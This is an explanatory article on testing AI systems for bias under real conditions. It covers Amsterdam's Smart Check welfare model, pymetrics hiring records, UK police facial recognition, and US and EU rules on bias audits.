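A live trial is the most realistic test of a corrected model, but few organisations have let outsiders examine one. Amsterdam did so with Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first check, and hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

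The model scored each application on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

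The model's error rates come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so officials ran the newsroom's tests on the real data and returned the totals. The table shows the original model's results by citizenship. A "positive" is a flag for investigation, which is a burden on the person flagged.

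| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

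It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants, so the test was much like a silent run. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, men were 14% more likely than women, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

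The city responded by reweighting the training data. It gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. The city did not try to correct the bias against men. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap in the last row of the table. It also found a wider gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and other people.

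The city reported in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that the corrected model treated groups more equally than the existing caseworker process on almost all sensitive characteristics. When the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023, the bias reversed.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
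| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, silent test | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were barely more likely to be right than theirs. The city's summary, on openresearch.amsterdam, says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and that false positives fell, but it gives no figures and calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

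In November 2023 the alderman in charge stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. By the time it was stopped, the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

The decision returned the first check to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. No one knows whether they would have been more or less biased than the model in those months, because the model did all the screening. Leaving a random share of applications to caseworkers would have allowed a direct comparison.

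### Why the bias reversed

Chance could explain the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men. The model would then have flagged far more people than caseworkers had, since they flagged only about 7% in total, rightly or wrongly. Lighthouse Reports describes the nationality gap as substantial, so chance is a weaker explanation there, but its article omits the group sizes needed to check.

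Reweighting is unlikely to fully explain why the gaps reversed in the pilot. It targeted only nationality, but the sex gap reversed too. Before the pilot, reweighting had brought the nationality gap close to zero without reversing it.

Something therefore probably changed between the tests and the pilot, which began more than a year after the last test application. The most obvious difference is that far fewer live applications contained a problem, but this alone would have had the opposite effect. The rates in the first table imply that 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applications in that dataset deserved investigation. Suppose reweighting had equalised the city's measure there, with 15% of each whole group wrongly flagged. Only 40% of non-Dutch applications and 53% of Dutch ones were sound, so the model would have wrongly flagged 37% of the sound non-Dutch applications and 28%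 of the sound Dutch ones. Nearly all live applications are sound, so those error rates would have produced a gap against non-Dutch people in the pilot.

The applicants may have changed in other ways, or the investigators may have judged them differently. In the silent test, experts rechecked applications without consequences, while the pilot's outcomes came from real investigations. If investigators were more inclined to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of them would count as wrongly flagged, and the model would seem biased against Dutch applicants. The pilot's pattern matched the caseworkers' own, but this explanation remains untested.

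The correction may still have contributed, because the city had fitted it to the older data. In the first table, the gap on the city's chosen measure is 4 percentage points. If the original model's gap among the pilot's applicants would have been only 1 point, a 4-point correction would have produced a 3-point gap in the other direction. The most likely explanation for the nationality reversal is that the pilot's applicants differed from those in the older data, which made the correction too strong. Running the original model on the pilot's applications would help to test this, although outcomes would be missing for many of the people whom only that model flagged.

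Smart Check is good evidence for the modest claim about deployment-like testing. A fairly realistic test exposed the model's original bias, but the corrected model's good result did not hold when the city piloted it. But this is one model in one city, and the pilot was too small to measure the new bias precisely.

### A hiring vendor's record across 1,746 jobs

Records of deployed systems can cover far more people than a pilot. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained 4,197,168 job applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from about 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

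These applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random profiles in its own database. The model then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The vendor aimed to remove bias from every model before use. Outside researchers whom it funded had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were constrained in training to avoid adverse impact.

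This appears to have worked when all the applications are pooled. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and found no violation of the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues object that US guidelines apply the rule to each job. They therefore tested every position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race, and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

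| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 0.5% |

The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Even without the correction, chance could not explain the result for Black applicants. Each position's test compares a group with whichever of the other three did best, so if no true gaps existed, up to about 58 of the 772 positions might show a significant gap. The actual count was 136, even though it included only positions that also failed the four-fifths rule.

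Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, 26% of their total, to the positions that remained after correction. If the models had recommended them at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of these applications would have succeeded. The average gap is 29 percentage points, so many of these positions must have failed the rule by a wide margin.

### How pooling hides a gap

Pooled rates depend on both where people apply and how each model treats them. Suppose two groups apply for two jobs, one easy to get and one selective, and group B is at a disadvantage in both.

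| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy job | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Selective job | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, yet B has the higher pooled rate because most of its members applied for the easy job. Pooling can hide a gap when some jobs favour one group and others favour another. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The vendor's overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal. Pooling may also hide large gaps in a few jobs if many others have none.

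Grouping the jobs into broad occupations still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematics, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 limit, but 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact before correction. Among the named occupations, only architecture and engineering had a combined ratio below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they cannot say why the debiasing failed in these positions. One plausible reason is that the applicants differed from the people each model was trained on, who were a client's employees and random people from the pymetrics database. The fairness constraints may also have relied on small samples for some groups.

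Only 40% of applicants reported their race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted adverse impact, because many positions had too few known members of a group to analyse. But people who report their race may differ from those who don't, which could bias the rates in either direction. The race categories were American, although applicants came from around the world and London was their most common city.

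The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, and did not know how employers used the recommendations. The unequal selection rates they found may justify an investigation, but do not establish that the models were unlawful or that a fairer one would have served the employer equally well. The results also do not show how common such gaps are today among vendors that screen résumés with language models.

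### Effects that one employer cannot see

In the same records, a single vendor's models rejected 4% of the people who applied to ten positions from all ten. If the decisions had been independent and every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data, only about 0.02% would have been rejected all ten times. Part of the difference arose because applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so several models used the same data, and because 42 models served positions at more than one company.

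For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies, and found that the rate of rejection by every employer matched what independent decisions would produce. They take this as a sign that the excess may be specific to centralised screening. The experiment's design weakens the comparison, because its designers had made the résumés equally appealing, which left employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate recruiters would also agree on some of them.

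The researchers then had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with hundreds of its models, including many for jobs they had never applied to. At least 52 of the 495 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results. However, applicants would have to try about 25 plausible positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. An employer that tested only its own model, however realistically, would miss this correlation between models' decisions.

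Chatbots raise a similar problem of scale, because one with hundreds of millions of users could reinforce stereotypes through differences too subtle for any one user to notice. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their first names, which it can store and use in later conversations. Most fairness research concerns people whom a system assesses, such as job applicants, but the paper points out that people may use chatbots more often to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. An evaluation of a chatbot as people use it therefore has to cover the user as well as anyone the conversation is about.

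### A correction that police forces reversed

Of these cases, the British police's image searches come closest to showing a mitigation that worked in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, comparing images of unknown people, often from CCTV or phones, with some 19 million custody photographs. Trained staff and then an investigating officer review the software's list of possible matches.

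The Home Office commissioned a test of this software, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 real custody images. The database included the volunteer's own picture in 3,513 searches. It did not in another 3,914, so any match in those searches was false. The software reports a match only if two faces are similar enough to meet a set threshold.

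| | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The gap in false matches was widest for Black women. At the lower threshold, 9.9% of searches with their photographs produced a false match, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At the higher threshold of 0.9, no search produced a false match, which closed that gap, but the software missed more correct matches, at rates that differed between groups.

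A false match harms the person in the database whom police may wrongly suspect, not the person in the submitted image. The laboratory therefore points out that who appears on the lists also depends on whom police search for and whose pictures are in the database. The laboratory's own database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

The size of the racial gap is uncertain. Even if all 3,914 searches had used White faces, a rate of 0.04% would mean fewer than two false matches, so one more could substantially change the ratio between that rate and another group's. Each volunteer also supplied about ten test pictures, so a few people with many lookalikes in the database could raise their group's rate considerably.

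Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, according to its own documents. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current threshold.

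Nobody has published how many of the matches lost to the higher threshold were correct. In the laboratory's test, the system still found 92% of correct matches at a threshold of 0.9, but the volunteers' photographs were generally sharp and well posed. With blurred CCTV images, it would probably miss more correct matches than the test suggests.

The police already had the test result and chose to accept the bias, so better testing would not have been enough here. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could not press them on it. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after the police chiefs did. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but the number of people they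 questioned after a false match is not known.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it planned to test in operation in early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national service found every correct match and made no false ones in any group across a range of thresholds. This is much better than Cognitec's result, but it also comes from a laboratory test. Error rates from ordinary police searches are needed to show whether the algorithm performs equally well across groups in use.

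## What laws and official guidance require of bias tests

Most discrimination law prohibits certain decisions or outcomes without requiring any particular test. Some newer AI rules require testing, but they often let whoever runs the test choose the data or measure.

| Rule | What to test | Data | Who tests, and when | Would a benchmark do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines | Selection rates by race, sex and ethnic group, for each job | The employer's own applicants | The employer, from its continuing records | No |
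| US budget-office memo M-25-21 | Whether high-impact AI works as expected | Not specified | The federal agency, before use | Probably not alone |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and their combinations | Past use of the tool | An independent auditor, within the year before use | Only if data on past use are too scarce |
| California's employment rules | No compulsory test | Not specified | The employer, if it wants evidence for its defence | It may count as evidence, probably weak |
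| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The data for bias, and the system against measures set in advance | Representative of the people and setting of the intended use | The developer, before sale | Only if it matches the intended use |

### The US standard for each job

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued in 1978. Under their record-keeping section, *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), employers should keep information on adverse impact "for each job". If they find adverse impact, they also need evidence of validity, usually that the procedure predicts or measures performance in that job. A vendor's average over all its clients, like the one that hid the gaps in pymetrics' records, does not meet this standard.

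In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that balanced hiring totals do not excuse an earlier test that disproportionately screens out one group. An employer that uses an AI assistant to choose whom to interview therefore needs to examine that step separately for bias.

Under the guidelines, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an employer may use validity evidence from elsewhere if the jobs involve substantially the same work. The employer may not substitute a test's reputation or its publisher's promotional material for that evidence. A benchmark result might help show that a tool is accurate, but it can't replace the employer's own selection rates. It could also reveal a better option. Under the 2024 edition, an employer should investigate an alternative procedure if someone shows it evidence that the alternative is valid for the same job and has less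 adverse impact.

### Federal policy since 2025

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how these requirements apply to AI tools, but the agency removed it from its website in January 2025. That April, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It objected that they "contemplate liability based on disparate effects alone" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). Under its reading, applicants would have to show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, and employers could defend almost any practice with a rational business purpose. A gap in selection rates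 would then be weaker evidence than it is now, and matched pairs might become more important because they isolate one possible cause.

The federal personnel agency, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. As of early December, the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity.

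None of these steps repeals Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Applicants can still sue if a particular procedure causes a disparity, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and necessary. The National Law Review notes that rescission would leave this liability in place while removing the standard method of proving the defence. State enforcement also continues. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that 14 state attorneys general reaffirmed disparate-impact liability in September.

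### Tests of the government's own systems

The White House budget office made the clearest official demand for deployment-like testing in its 2024 memo M-24-10. It asked federal agencies to make their tests of AI "mirror as closely as possible" the setting where they planned to use it (quoted in Zollo and colleagues).

The office replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps a looser version of the requirement. Before using high-impact AI, agencies must test it and prepare risk-reduction plans that reflect the outcomes they expect in the real world. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model can send it queries and observe the outputs, or give the vendor data to test it on.

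M-25-21 still requires agencies to assess effects on civil rights, but it drops M-24-10's separate instruction to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and reduce them. An agency could therefore run a very realistic test of accuracy without comparing groups.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might face a discrimination claim under another law.

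The audit normally uses records of how the tool treated real applicants, which are more realistic than a benchmark. These records may come from several employers, and an employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. However, pooling can hide a gap between groups in a particular job.

The prescribed measure may also not match how the employer selects candidates. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants.

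| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (the audit's measure) | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |
| In the top 10% (the employer's decision) | 13% | 7% | 0.54 |

The published audit would show a ratio of 0.92, although group B gets interviews at about half the rate of group A.

Compliance has been poor, or at least hard to see. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have had to publish one, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Mills reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Mills also reports that since January 2026 the city has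 issued its first fines, but doesn't name any employer that was fined.

### State rules that reward testing

California's employment rules on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these systems, and an employer can't escape liability by blaming the software, as PYMNTS explains in *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The rules do not require a bias test, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how recent and thorough the testing was, what the results were and how the employer responded. An old benchmark score for the underlying model would probably count for little. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

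Under a Connecticut law in force since October 2026, using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim, but the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, according to Mills.

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was more demanding. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and most users to assess each system's impact every year, but it did not prescribe a dataset or a fairness measure. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026, before the original duties took effect. Companies that planned their testing around the 2024 law therefore need to plan it again under the new one.

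### Mobley v. Workday

In a closely watched US case on AI hiring, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The case has not yet produced a finding on bias.

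On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that its customers make the decisions and configure the tools, and that for most of the people who joined, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

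The dispute shows how hard it is to test a system after it has been used. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from Workday contain no ages. Workday points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence in Workday's favour, since most applications fail at any employer. Comparing older and younger applicants' selection rates at the two sets of employers would be more informative, but would require the missing ages. A benchmark of the software could not establish which applicants it scored or what each employer then did.

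### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most systems for screening job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and take account of the place and setting in which customers will use the system. A developer would therefore struggle to justify testing a hiring tool for Spain only on a public benchmark of US census records. However, developers of hiring tools assess their own compliance and don't need an outside auditor's approval.

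Checking for bias may require data that European privacy law tightly restricts, such as ethnicity, religion or health. Article 10 lets developers of high-risk systems use such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not restricted in this way, so ordinary privacy rules apply to them.

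Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act allow a developer to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before selling it. The national authority must approve the test plan, and in most cases participants must give informed consent. Participants can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more.

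These safeguards make sense for people whose jobs are at stake, but they limit what a test can show. Applicants who consent may differ from those who refuse, and even a year may be too short to collect enough applicants from a small group.

The Act treats general-purpose models differently. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", a description that fits benchmarks much better. This division is sensible because the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, while the seller of a hiring tool knows what the tool is for.

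The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its main duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Companies should check the Act's current text before relying on the original date. The Commission also proposed letting more organisations use sensitive data to look for bias.

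### Choosing a favourable test

When a rule requires "appropriate" testing without further detail, a developer can try several reasonable tests and report the one that its system passes. Zollo and colleagues call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, a term they take from earlier work. It can happen without bad intentions, for instance if a team keeps revising a test until the results look good.

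The hiring model in the shared example has an impact ratio of 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Its developer could truthfully report that its error rates are equal across groups, or that its selection rates differ by only 12 percentage points. A language model offers even more choices, including the wording of the prompt, the answer format and the treatment of refusals. Suppose that a biased system has a 20% chance of passing any one acceptable test. If the developer can choose among ten independent tests, the chance that the system passes at least one is

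1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Real tests of one system overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer's advantage still grows with the number of tests it can try in private.

Detailed protocols for bias tests would make results comparable and give honest developers a clear target. Zollo and colleagues observe that current frameworks leave basic questions open, such as which conditions of use a test should reproduce and who is liable when a user modifies the model. They partly blame researchers, who have not yet produced reliable methods that regulators could adopt, and argue that the methods must improve before the rules can.

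That argument also supports flexibility for now, because a protocol written too early could make a poor test compulsory. New York's median rule is precise, but a test that follows it can fail to measure the decision that matters. Alvarez and colleagues note that no regulator or scientific body has produced a universal standard for fairness, and that different fields probably need different approaches. They cite an experiment in which 29 research teams used the same data to study whether footballers' skin colour affected how many red cards they received. The teams chose different methods, and their results varied widely. Prescribing one analysis would have hidden that uncertainty, but a team free to publish any of the 29 could have chosen the result it preferred.

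Regulators could limit this freedom without prescribing the measure. They could require developers to choose their measures and limits before seeing any results, justify them for the intended use, and disclose every test they ran. Article 9 of the AI Act already requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance, but it does not require them to publish the tests their systems failed.
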